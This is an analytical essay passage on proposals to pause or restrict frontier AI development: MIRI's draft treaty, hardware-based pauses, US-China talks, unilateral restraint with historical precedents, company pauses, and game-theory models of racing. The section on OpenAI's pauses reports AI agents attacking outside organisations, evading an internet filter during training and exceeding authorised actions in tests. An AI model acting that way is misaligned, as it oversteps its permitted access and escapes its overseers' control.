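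A related draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would create a 15-seat council. The permanent members of the UN Security Council would hold five seats, and the council would decide most questions by majority vote. Smaller countries would probably find this fairer. But a majority could order an inspection that the United States or China opposed, so the two-power version seems more likely to win over the countries that matter most.

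Taiwan complicates both versions because it makes most of the world's advanced AI chips and China claims it as its territory. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could declare itself bound without joining, as it already does with the NPT.

#### Limits on training

Article IV sorts training by the number of operations it uses.

| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
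| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors on site must approve it in writing |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |

In the middle band, developers would have to hand over their code, give inspectors access to their data, and use only methods on an approved list. The agency could grant exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

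The limit on training compute is deliberately low. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train its V3 model, three times the limit, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models were already above it. People could keep using those models. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a new model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it.

#### The register of chips

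Article V covers any group of chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Every country would have 120 days to find these clusters, move them to declared sites and give the agency a register of their locations, types, quantities and serial numbers. Each country would update its register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Companies could still own their chips, and could use them remotely if they had to move them to a declared site.

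Sixteen H100s running at half capacity would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. A cluster of 100,000, also at half capacity, would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in less than three hours. Knowing where the big data centres are would therefore be of little use unless inspectors also knew what the chips were doing. Under Article VII, the owners would have to switch the chips off if the agency couldn't be confident of what they were being used for.

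Under Article VI, new chips would be tracked from the factory to a declared site. Members could normally sell chips to one another but not to outsiders. Selling the machines that make chips would need the consent of the whole Council, because a country might join, build up its chip industry and then leave.

#### Limits on research

Scher and colleagues use an estimate that better methods cut the operations needed to reach a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. After four years at that rate, 16 H100s could do in about nine days what now takes them two years.

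Article VIII restricts research into better general training methods, ways of spreading training over many small sites, and more powerful AI chips. The agency would decide which work to monitor and which to prohibit. Members could not fund, teach or publish prohibited work. Under Article IX, American and Chinese officials could interview researchers in related fields and place auditors in high-risk organisations.

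MIRI estimates that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical researchers, so governments might be able to keep track of many of them. But a few people working on a different approach to AI with ordinary computers could escape notice, as acknowledged in the draft. Models that can do research could also be used for banned work. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), running a model takes relatively few chips, so inspectors would have to monitor virtually every relevant cluster to be confident that this wasn't happening.

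#### Breaches and exit

Article X protects whistleblowers and offers them asylum. It also allows up to 20 "challenge inspections" a year in each country, with access to a suspected site within 24 hours. MIRI borrowed these inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention but made them easier to block. The Convention lets an inspection go ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes against it. MIRI's draft requires every Council member to approve, so the United States or China could prevent an inspection of its own sites.

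The same veto would apply to disputes under Article XI, so the Council could probably never condemn either founding member. The two would rely on their own intelligence services and on Article XII, which allows any member to act alone against a violator. Except in emergencies, members would start with trade sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. If those failed, they could resort to sabotage or military strikes on AI facilities.

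A country could leave under Article XV with 12 months' notice, compared with three months under the NPT. During that year it would have to surrender or disable its chip clusters and chipmaking machines, and it would still face Article XII afterwards. A small country might comply, but the United States or China would hardly give up its chips first if it were leaving in order to race. Scher and colleagues mention stronger measures, such as switches that would let each power permanently shut down the other's data centres, but leave them out of the draft.

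#### What MIRI concedes

Scher and colleagues say that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist. They think the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but that new methods of developing AI could undermine it. They call many of their numbers guesses. The old treaties they cite show that governments can accept such measures, but they don't claim this proves the measures would work for AI.

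In August 2025 MIRI thought existing models probably couldn't do much to help create superintelligence, so a treaty would mainly need to control new training. That assumption is now less secure. In June 2026 Anthropic warned that AI systems might be able to design and train their own successors within two years, according to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026). If that happens, a treaty will also have to control how people use existing models, which MIRI expects to be more intrusive.

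### Howard's "Inner Space" treaties

Howard (2002), in *Nanotechnology and Mass Destruction*, sketched two treaties for nanotechnology, which was much less developed then than AI is now. The version that would permit nanotechnology adapts the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, replacing outer space with the "inner space" of atoms and molecules. Countries could explore this space freely for peaceful purposes but could not develop nanotechnological weapons. They would be responsible for what their companies did, pay for damage abroad and open their facilities to one another's inspectors.

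The stricter version would ban all engineering at that scale, even for medicine or industry. An Organisation for the Prohibition of Nanotechnology would carry out inspections and could refer violators to the Security Council.

Howard offered both as sketches to start a debate, but no such treaty followed. He expected governments to prefer regulation because they were investing so much money. Congress, for example, had approved about $604 million for nanotechnology in 2002. He admitted he didn't know how inspectors would distinguish defensive from offensive research, or examine companies without exposing their secrets. He also thought negotiators could not know what to control until the technology took shape, and by then it might be too late.

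Howard thought that governments had to choose between regulating nanotechnology and abolishing it, because a treaty could not do both. MIRI's draft treaty combines the two approaches for AI, banning training above a threshold of computing power and supervising it below. This is possible because computing power is a rough, measurable guide to how capable a model might be, whereas Howard had no comparable measure for nanotechnology.

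### Plan A

Plan A, a 2026 proposal by Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, would allow much more development than MIRI's draft. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) outlines its timetable. The United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, pause frontier development in 2035 at about the level of the best human experts, and resume it in 2040. During the pause, each country would declare its computing power, and inspectors would count the chips and audit the data centres.

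The two governments might find this easier to accept, because they would get many of the benefits before having to stop. MIRI would probably consider 2035 too late, since it wants to halt before AI can automate AI research. It also thinks a pause of about five years could reduce the risk substantially but might not be long enough.

*Agreements Have a Clock* raises a different concern, that the pause could collapse before the five years are up. If a side that cheated could secretly advance faster as time went on, the other would have less time to respond, and the two would have to monitor each other more closely. Eventually, they might be unwilling to accept the monitoring required.

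### Chips that can run models but not train them

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere proposed a ten-year pause enforced through hardware. Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make "inference-only" chips, which can run a finished model but lack some of the operations needed to train one efficiently. The chips could also block any model that had not passed safety tests.

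William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, two of the researchers, explained the plan to Nautilus. They assume that the United States and China both want to pause but do not trust each other. A handful of governments could control the supply of new chips, because some stages of production are close to monopolies. One Dutch company, for example, makes all the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. Existing training chips would need registration and monitoring, but they would gradually matter less because AI chips typically last only a few years.

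Fithian thinks cheating at the necessary scale would be hard to hide. He said that OpenAI probably spent four to six months training GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips, and that all of China has less hardware than OpenAI.

His argument is strongest at the start of the pause. If Astra's chips were only as fast as H100s and ran at half capacity, its training took roughly 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times MIRI's ceiling. But if training methods kept becoming three times as efficient each year, after ten years 16 H100s could train a similar model in about 12 days. Progress would probably be slower, because researchers would have fewer chips for experiments. Still, a ten-year pause that controlled only hardware would carry a considerable risk that progress wouldn't slow enough.

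### Talks between the United States and China

President Trump and President Xi met in late September 2026. On 25 September the United States announced a channel between the two governments for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". China's statement the next day called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The United States said both countries had agreed to the term "super intelligence", while China said it valued the American use of the term. The difference may be minor, but a treaty would need an agreed name and definition for whatever it limited.

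The next exchange was due by November. Neither government announced a limit on AI development in September, and even an exchange held on time would fall far short of one. Nautilus reported that autumn that both governments had so far refused to slow AI through regulation.

MIRI's own plan for reaching a treaty in stages gives some idea of how far off one is. The two powers would begin with a joint declaration on responsible AI. They would then set up secure communications, confidentially report their most consequential systems to each other every year, and give notice of large training runs. They would negotiate a ban only after that. The incident channel provides part of the second stage.

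A communication channel between rival governments can be useful long before they sign a treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963 and agreed to limit their long-range missiles in 1972. Governments may not have nine years to reach an agreement on AI, and dialogue doesn't commit either side to using the time well.

### Whether a great power would sign

The NPT, with its exception for five nuclear powers, fits Trager's view that arms control rarely limits the powerful. The Chemical Weapons Convention made no such exception, but by then chemical weapons had lost much of their military value for the leading powers. The START treaty of 1991, which MIRI's defenders can cite against this view, required the United States and the Soviet Union to phase out more than 4,000 warheads each, but each could still deploy 6,000, so neither lost its ability to deter the other.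 MIRI accepts that the United States would lose its lead in AI under the agreement MIRI proposes.

Supporters of a treaty reply that superintelligence is not an ordinary weapon. If the American and Chinese governments both believed that it would probably kill their own people, each would prefer mutual restraint to winning the race, and the prisoner's dilemma would become a stag hunt. A treaty with good inspections could then work. MIRI expects leaders to find the political will once they understand the danger. Holliday told Nautilus that attitudes could change within months if AI-enabled attacks crippled important infrastructure.

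The treaty therefore depends on a shared belief that neither government seems to hold yet. Each would also have to believe the other was sincere. Fudan University noted that Anthropic called for an industry-wide pause days after reportedly filing to sell shares at a valuation near $1 trillion. Chinese officials who already suspect American motives might see the call as an attempt to protect a commercial lead.

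The weaker side's position could be easier to improve. *AI breakout time* (2026), a post written shortly before the September summit, proposes a pause modelled on the nuclear deal that aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from a bomb. Governments could freeze every company at its present level, or let the others catch up with the leader before all of them stopped. Catching up would give China a better reason to sign, but American companies would have to wait while their rivals closed the gap.

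### What a ban would cost

A ban would deny people the benefits of better AI, perhaps including medical discoveries that require more capable general models. MIRI replies that everyone could keep using existing models, and that companies could still develop narrow systems for drug discovery, materials science and similar work. These exceptions would preserve many of the benefits, but not all. The NPT could offer countries reactors because a reactor is not itself a weapon, but a general model that is better at medicine may also be better at AI research.

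Countries would have to give up more if inspections failed. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that countries that do not trust chip monitoring might, as a last resort, turn off their AI chips and let rival inspectors confirm it. They would then lose the use of existing models too.

Whether the treaty's benefits outweigh its drawbacks depends mainly on how large the danger is. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction is unacceptable, and that governments already take strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely. Someone who thinks the chance is one in 100,000, or that companies can solve the safety problem as they go, could reasonably reject a halt of several decades. That person might still accept registration and inspection, which would make a later halt possible.

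The agreement could also give governments more control over people, since they would track researchers and concentrate AI hardware in monitored places. MIRI proposes narrow legal powers and transparency as safeguards. It argues that the present course is worse, because superintelligence might give one to ten people unmatched power. The comparison is fair if somebody would otherwise build a superintelligence and keep control of it. If that isn't going to happen soon, people would lose freedom to surveillance and get less protection than MIRI promises.

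### Whether enforcement would lead to war

Article XII is the most dangerous part of MIRI's draft. Members would agree in advance not to treat a permitted strike as aggression, but a country that never joined would not have made that promise. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which applies if "an armed attack occurs". Some lawyers extend that right to an attack that is about to happen, but extending it to a training run would go much further.

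Scher and colleagues reply that force would be a last resort and that being open about it would make violations less likely. Anyone who used it would have to explain publicly what they were targeting, try to spare civilians and stop once the danger had passed. They could not seize territory or use the agreement as an excuse to overthrow a government. States that feared a rival's superintelligence might attack its data centres even without a treaty, and these rules could at least make the attackers' intentions clearer.

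This is more convincing for weak countries than for strong ones. MIRI's precedents include the American bombing of Iraq in 1998 and the Israeli and American strikes on Iran in 2025, and neither target had nuclear weapons. An attack on a data centre in China or the United States could start a nuclear war, so a threat to attack one might not be credible. A more credible threat between those two countries would be to leave the agreement and resume development. That would deter cheating only if the other side discovered it before the cheating country gained a decisive lead.

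## Abstaining alone and leading by example

Rivals who can't agree on a treaty can still hold back one at a time. A state or company that abstains alone needs nobody's consent, and it can start the same day. People give four different reasons for doing it:

- Building the technology is wrong, whatever anyone else does. A chemist who refuses to work on nerve gas need not believe that the refusal will stop the work.
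- The technology is against the holder's own interest. A weapon may be hard to use, dangerous to store or easy for enemies to copy.
- Restraint shows good faith, so a rival that sees it may decide that it can safely hold back too.
- Restraint gives the one who abstains the standing to ask others for the same, perhaps through a law or treaty.

Refusing a technology on moral grounds doesn't depend on how a rival responds. Neither does refusing it out of self-interest, provided the technology would do its owner more harm than good even if the rival had it. The technology's own costs and dangers can then have the same effect as the penalty in the earlier prisoner's dilemma. A show of good faith achieves nothing unless a rival notices it, believes it and responds. Standing also depends on others, but these may be voters, legislators or third countries, so it can be worth having even if the main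 rival ignores the example.

### Bill Joy's case for relinquishment

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, drew on several of these reasons in his April 2000 *Wired* essay, "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". He worried about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics. A nuclear bomb takes rare materials and a large industrial effort, but he expected small groups to need only knowledge and cheap equipment to misuse the newer technologies. Their products might also copy themselves, so a single accident or attack could keep spreading. He doubted defences would help, and thought a worldwide shield against runaway nanomachines might itself attack living things.

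Joy proposed "relinquishment", or giving up the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. His main precedent was the American decision to abandon biological weapons without waiting for any other country. As he read it, the United States had realised that these weapons would be hard to invent but easy to copy, so developing them would create new threats to the country.

Joy also wanted scientists and engineers to adopt a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath and to report violations even if it required great personal sacrifice. He endorsed a call by Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, for all scientists to stop working on weapons of mass destruction. He could imagine someday being morally obliged to stop his own work on software.

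Scientists have occasionally abstained by resigning. Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project in late 1944, after learning that Germany had no serious bomb programme, and the project went on without him. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", as UA.News reported. Both companies kept developing AI. Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026) reports that Coxon later spoke at a protest by more than 100 people outside Anthropic's headquarters. A resignation may satisfy a person's conscience and draw public attention, but it can slow a project only if those who leave are hard to replace.

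### Brown and Duguid's reply

In *Don't Count Society Out* (Brown and Duguid, 2001), John Seely Brown, then Xerox's chief scientist, and the researcher Paul Duguid accused Joy of tunnel vision for trying to predict the future from technology alone. Some energy experts had made the same mistake as late as 1974, when they expected about 4,000 American nuclear power plants by the end of the century. The country had about 100 by then, because costs, politics and protest had limited construction.

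Brown and Duguid thought Joy had missed similar restraints on the technologies he feared. Genetically modified crops had seemed unstoppable in the late 1990s, but within a few years regulators, consumers and protesters had restrained the industry. The company behind StarLink, a modified maize, earned less than $1 million from licensing it, then faced costs of hundreds of millions when it contaminated other crops. Brown and Duguid also pointed out that anything that copies itself depends on its surroundings, which people can change.

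They considered individual refusal a weak answer to a threat as large as the one Joy described, and called for new institutions instead. They also warned that exaggerated fears can do harm. Thomas Malthus's reasoning implied that the population would be 256 times larger by 2000, but it grew about sixfold. His argument helped justify the harsh nineteenth-century Poor Laws.

This reply is strongest for technologies that companies sell to the public. A secret weapons programme has no customers who might boycott it, and protesters can't slow down work they don't know about. Brown and Duguid also wrote that computer science was almost as far as ever from a machine with the learning abilities and language of a five-year-old, a reassurance that is much less convincing now. They were right that refusal alone wouldn't be enough, but Joy also wanted a system of verification, which he admitted would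 be difficult to reconcile with companies' trade secrets.

### Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons

On 25 November 1969, in the decision that Joy admired, President Nixon announced that the United States would give up all methods of biological warfare, dispose of its stocks and limit its research to defensive work such as vaccines. In February 1970 he extended the ban to toxins, the poisons that living things produce. He asked for nothing in return, and hoped that "the examples we set today" would contribute to peace.

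In "A Farewell to Germs" (2002), Jonathan Tucker reconstructed Nixon's reasons for renouncing biological weapons. Trials over the Pacific in the 1960s had suggested that germs could kill people across very large areas. But an infection takes days to disable anyone, and wind and sunlight can ruin an attack, so commanders couldn't count on germs in battle. The United States could already deter a biological attack with nuclear weapons. Nixon told his speechwriter William Safire that he would respond with a nuclear strike if anyone used germs against the country.

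Advisers also worried that other countries would copy the weapons. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, argued that American research would show poorer states how to make a cheap weapon of mass killing. Because the United States already had a large nuclear arsenal, it had little to gain from a cheap substitute and much to lose if other countries acquired one. The government also faced political pressure after thousands of sheep died near an army testing ground in Utah in 1968. Nerve gas had probably killed them, but the incident drew attention to biological weapons too.

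Nixon kept chemical weapons, which his generals valued more than biological ones. He promised only that the United States would not be the first to use lethal or incapacitating chemicals, and American forces kept using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam.

### The convention and the secret Soviet programme

Nixon's decision made it easier to agree on a treaty. Britain had already proposed one on biological weapons alone, and in 1971 the Soviet Union dropped its demand that any treaty cover chemical weapons too. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in 1975. It forbids countries to develop, make or stockpile germs and toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. A country that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union could veto action there.

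Negotiators left out inspections partly because the Soviet government had long resisted them on its territory. Inspections would also have been difficult because vaccine factories can be used to make biological weapons. American officials could accept the lack of inspections because they had already decided to do without the weapons.

The United States had destroyed its military stocks by 1973. But officials at the Central Intelligence Agency had kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin, against the president's order, and a Senate investigation made this public in 1975.

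The Soviet Union cheated on a far larger scale. Soon after signing the convention, it set up Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian drug and vaccine organisation. Its scientists used new genetic techniques to make bacteria resistant to antibiotics, and its factories prepared to produce anthrax and other agents in bulk. The programme, including the military laboratories, employed tens of thousands of people.

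In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed infected meat. American intelligence suspected a weapons plant, but no other country had the right to inspect it. Meselson thought the meat story plausible until he was able to study the outbreak in Russia in the early 1990s. His team found that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

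Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the Soviet biological weapons programme. British and American leaders confronted Mikhail Gorbachev, and their experts visited several sites in 1991. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992 and ordered an end to it. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, moved to the United States that year and supplied many more details. Russia has never opened its main military laboratories to Western experts.

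Historians don't fully know why the Soviet government ignored the American example. Some Soviet officials apparently believed the United States was secretly continuing its programme. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, suggested that double agents working for the Federal Bureau of Investigation had encouraged this belief by passing on false information. Other officials may have seen an opportunity in a field the United States had left.

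The renunciation failed as an act of good faith towards the Soviet Union. It did help to produce a convention that most countries have joined, but few of them had ever had a serious biological weapons programme to give up. The decision was still reasonable for the United States, because its nuclear weapons continued to deter attack and the Soviet Union never gained a decisive advantage from its biological weapons. The case therefore supports Joy's advice when a technology is of little use to its holder, but AI companies and their governments consider frontier models very useful.

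The Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspections, was less successful than the American renunciation that preceded it. The Soviet government violated the convention for well over a decade, and even an accident that killed dozens of people did not expose the violation. The United States could not prove that it was complying either, which made it easier for suspicious Soviet officials to assume that it was lying. When other governments tried to add inspections in 2001, the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would miss cheats and expose commercial and defence secrets.

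### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stricter safeguards for more capable models. The company said it would pause training if its models became too capable for its safeguards. The policy allowed an exception in an emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards catastrophe.

Rivals soon copied the form of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, with OpenAI publishing a similar framework in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. But in 2025 OpenAI said that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, which makes its commitment depend on how the least careful rival behaves.

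On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its policy with a version that dropped the pledge. It would now pause for lack of safeguards only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. It promised instead to publish safety plans and reports on the risks of its models. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, Semafor's report that month, attributed the change to competition.

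As far as anyone outside Anthropic knows, the pledge never stopped a training run, so it delayed the company little. Its history suggests that a company can easily promise to pause while the dangerous models are still some way off, and may reconsider as they get closer. Under the new policy, Anthropic will consider stopping only when it can do so without losing its lead.

### OpenAI's pauses and its shelved model

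OpenAI paused twice after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. In August it disclosed that it had halted reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on models it was preparing for release. It kept its largest planned run of this type on hold until 28 August, according to the company's *Path to Astra* (2026). The company said it was slowing both development and release because of security and alignment concerns, as Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model*. (Alignment means getting a model to act as people intend.)

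The August pause did not cover all training, and customers began to receive GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after the large run restarted, so any delay to that release was probably short. Anthropic also suspended some of its riskier training and its outside cybersecurity tests for several weeks that summer. But it had its own reason to do so, since it had announced on 30 July that its systems had hacked three organisations, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

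The September pause was broader. The Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) that on September 20 an agent in a training run got around a filter on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused all other training, evaluation and use of tools by its most capable models until it was confident in new safeguards. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed government websites.

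OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. KTVU reported that the company's own researchers had raised safety concerns. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). GPT-6 Astra remained the company's flagship.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* describes the September pause as having "a real competitive cost", but gives no figure. The clearest loss is the shelved model, because OpenAI gave up sales it had expected within weeks. According to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026), Altman had accepted in mid-September that a shift towards safety would be costly, but thought it was worth it to maintain confidence that American companies were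 developing AI responsibly.

Anthropic did not announce a matching stop in September. It kept releasing models during the autumn, including updates to its most advanced ones, as Scripps News noted in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. OpenAI complained that it was making such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories had comparable standards. It has since published its models' scores on perplexity, the measure it favours for shared limits, although it regards them as commercially sensitive. Publishing the scores is also a unilateral step, and rivals may learn more from it than from a pause whose details they can't check.

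Both times OpenAI paused, it seems to have done so more to fix problems than to lead by example. Its agents had attacked outsiders or escaped its controls, and it had good reasons of its own to stop until it understood why.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns its general abilities from huge amounts of data. He said no incident had prompted the delay, and that the company would extend it if progress on safety was not good enough by January.

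Some reports conflated this with other restrictions in the same essay. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes two of them. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved the classifiers that detect misuse, and it had limited its own staff's use of one model while it strengthened monitoring. Anthropic would also try waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. Amodei called this a small first step towards a speed limit, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

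Anthropic said it delayed mainly to better protect its model weights from theft and to improve the model's alignment. Nolan reported that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff from building models to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 others. UA.News added that it was training sensitive models on isolated computers and had fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities.

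Smaller research projects continued during the delay, and Amodei acknowledged that they would make up for part of the lost time. On the forum LessWrong, one reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic might have finished a round of pretraining and moved its computers to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that somebody inside the company would expose such a public claim if it were false. The embedded evaluators could provide better evidence than either guess if Anthropic lets them report on how it used its computers.

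Anthropic probably lost more progress to the delay than it would have a year earlier. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, METR had estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as the year before. At that rate, Anthropic makes about as much progress in six weeks as it did in 12 weeks at the old speed. But even if it made no progress for six weeks, it would still advance about 1.8 times as far in a year as it had at the old speed.

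Investors did not seem to mind the delay. Shares in Anthropic, a newly listed company, rose 15.9% that day, WPXI reported. The delay may not explain the rise, since Nolan also mentions rumours that weekend of a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption, which Anthropic had not confirmed.

In its own proposal that day, OpenAI cited the pause it had made in September and announced no new one. So far, OpenAI has been quicker to match Anthropic on evaluators than on costly delays.

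Amodei described the company's voluntary steps as "a demonstration of our belief in these principles", which he wants Congress to turn into law. He is mainly appealing to the company's credibility, and this can succeed if it persuades legislators, even if it doesn't persuade OpenAI. A new Congress was due to take office in January, at about the time the delay might end. The timing made one LessWrong reader suspicious, but a company that asks for a law has good reason to show first that it can operate under one.

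### Handing the lead to the careless

The main objection to holding back alone is that it lets a careless actor win. This is part of Amodei's case against a full stop. RogerDearnaley, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, illustrated the objection with rough numbers. Suppose things have an 80% chance of going well if the careful company builds advanced AI quickly, but only 60% if a rival does. If the careful company stops and a rival builds it instead, stopping has made the world less safe.

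A short delay is different because it may use up only part of the leader's margin. On the same numbers, a delay that gives rivals a 10% chance of overtaking is worthwhile if it raises the careful company's chance of success from 80% to a little over 82%. If the delay gives rivals a 50% chance of overtaking, the company would have to become certain of success to justify it. The objection is therefore strong when the race is close or the pause is long, and fairly weak when a leader pauses for a few weeks to fix a known fault.

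Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than a few months ahead of each other or 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead over an American rival, but only about an eighth to a quarter of the lead over China. RogerDearnaley suspected that Anthropic felt able to wait because Chinese companies were finding it harder to train their models on the outputs of American ones, and because OpenAI had lost about as much time that autumn. If so, Anthropic lost little ground by waiting, partly because OpenAI, its closest rival, had already slowed down.

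thezvi thinks that the American lead over China is large enough to allow more caution than Amodei proposes. He also points out that Amodei has not said whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined it. If Amodei would refuse even then, the danger from careless rivals is not his main reason for continuing. As for Amodei's promise to stop if necessary, thezvi sees no explanation of how Anthropic would find out in time that it couldn't build AI safely.

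The objection also assumes that the careful company is safer and that its lead doesn't make everyone else hurry. Amodei believes that Anthropic can pull rivals towards better practices more strongly when it leads, but he admits that leading also speeds up the field and that its example still has some effect when it is behind. A company in second place could therefore set nearly the same example and perhaps put less pressure on the others.

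The leader's margin, whatever its size, is probably shorter than the time Amodei thinks safety work needs. In his September essay, he wrote that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. The six-week delay is about 6% to 12% of that time. Anthropic could repeat the delay once and still be ahead of a rival three months behind, but it would lose the lead with a third.

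## Whether racing pays, and whether restraint is returned

A company or state that holds back leaves its rival free to catch up. A good example or a voluntary code may persuade the rival to hold back too if the race is a stag hunt, in which each side does best by holding back as long as the other does. It won't if the race is a prisoner's dilemma, because each side then does better by racing whatever the other does.

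Advocates of racing usually think of the race as a prisoner's dilemma. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online post that disputes this view, quotes one of them, Hunter Ash: "Winner takes all, and there is no pause button." Studies for the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, leave more room for cooperation. Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, combined the two games in one model that accounts for states' beliefs about costs and timing. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, found that states might have reason to cooperate when a model includes the catastrophic risks they share.

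### When a state would rather pause

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, asked how bad losing control of a superintelligence would have to be for a state to prefer pausing to racing. Their model, which has not yet been peer-reviewed, has two states, a frontrunner and a laggard. Each decides once whether to race or pause, and then one of them builds superintelligence. That state has a 15% chance of losing control of the superintelligence if it raced, but will have made it safe if it paused.

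The payoffs are:

- 1 for a state that wins and keeps control
- 1 − *W* for a state whose rival wins and keeps control, where *W* runs from 0 (coming second costs nothing) to 1 (the winner takes all)
- −*C* for both states if the winner loses control

*C* therefore compares the catastrophe with the prize. At *C* = 2, the catastrophe is twice as bad as winning is good.

If both states make the same choice, the frontrunner's chance of winning is

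*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

Δ is the size of a racer's lead, and σ is the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. When σ is small, even a narrow lead almost guarantees victory. Racing while a rival pauses has the same effect as adding 0.15 to Δ.

Suppose that the two states are level, that the winner takes all (*W* = 1) and that σ is 0.2. Each has a 50% chance if they make the same choice. If only one races, its chance rises to 67.9% and the other's falls to 32.1%. A state can then compare its expected payoffs:

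| | It pauses | It races | Pausing is better if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival pauses | 0.5 | 0.679 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*) | *C* is above 0.76 |
| Rival races | 0.321 − 0.679 × 0.15*C* | 0.5 × 0.85 − 0.15*C* | *C* is above 2.16 |

When *C* is below 0.76, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. Between 0.76 and 2.16 it is a stag hunt, and above 2.16 each state would pause even if it knew that the other was racing. Within the stag hunt range, the trust required falls quickly as *C* rises. A state has to be about 70% sure that its rival will pause before it does better by pausing too when *C* = 1, but only about 6% sure when *C* = 2.

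A lead makes the frontrunner more willing to pause and the laggard less willing. With a lead of 0.2, the frontrunner has a 73% chance of winning if both make the same choice, so it has less to gain from racing. It will pause alongside a pausing rival at any positive *C*, and will pause whatever the rival does if *C* is above 0.70. The laggard will match a pause only if *C* is above 1.57. At *C* = 1, two equal states could sustain a joint pause, but here the frontrunner would pause while the laggard skipped its precautions and raced. A leader that is willing to pause should therefore be wary of assuming that its rival is too.

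Lowering the prize, *W*, from 1 to 0.7 cuts the two thresholds for equal states to 0.23 and 1.22, which supports the idea behind broad distribution. Reducing the uncertainty, σ, from 0.2 to 0.1 raises the thresholds to 1.59 and 8.86, because a small gain in speed is then more likely to decide the race.

The model assumes that when both states pause, one of them still gets a perfectly safe superintelligence, so a "pause" here is more like very careful development than the decades-long halt that MIRI wants. This assumption favors pausing, because a state would find a pause less attractive if it left some risk or never led to superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues also give both states the same *C* and let each choose only once, although they acknowledge that real governments hold different beliefs and have to think about elections.

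They suggest that governments increasingly see loss of control as harmful. Their evidence includes open letters by researchers, opinion polls, the Bletchley Declaration that 28 countries, including China, signed in 2023, and the safety institutes that several governments then set up. But most of the evidence is American or British, and no government action they cite is later than 2024. President Trump revoked one of those actions, President Biden's executive order on AI safety, in January 2025.

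### The argument that the race is a trust dilemma

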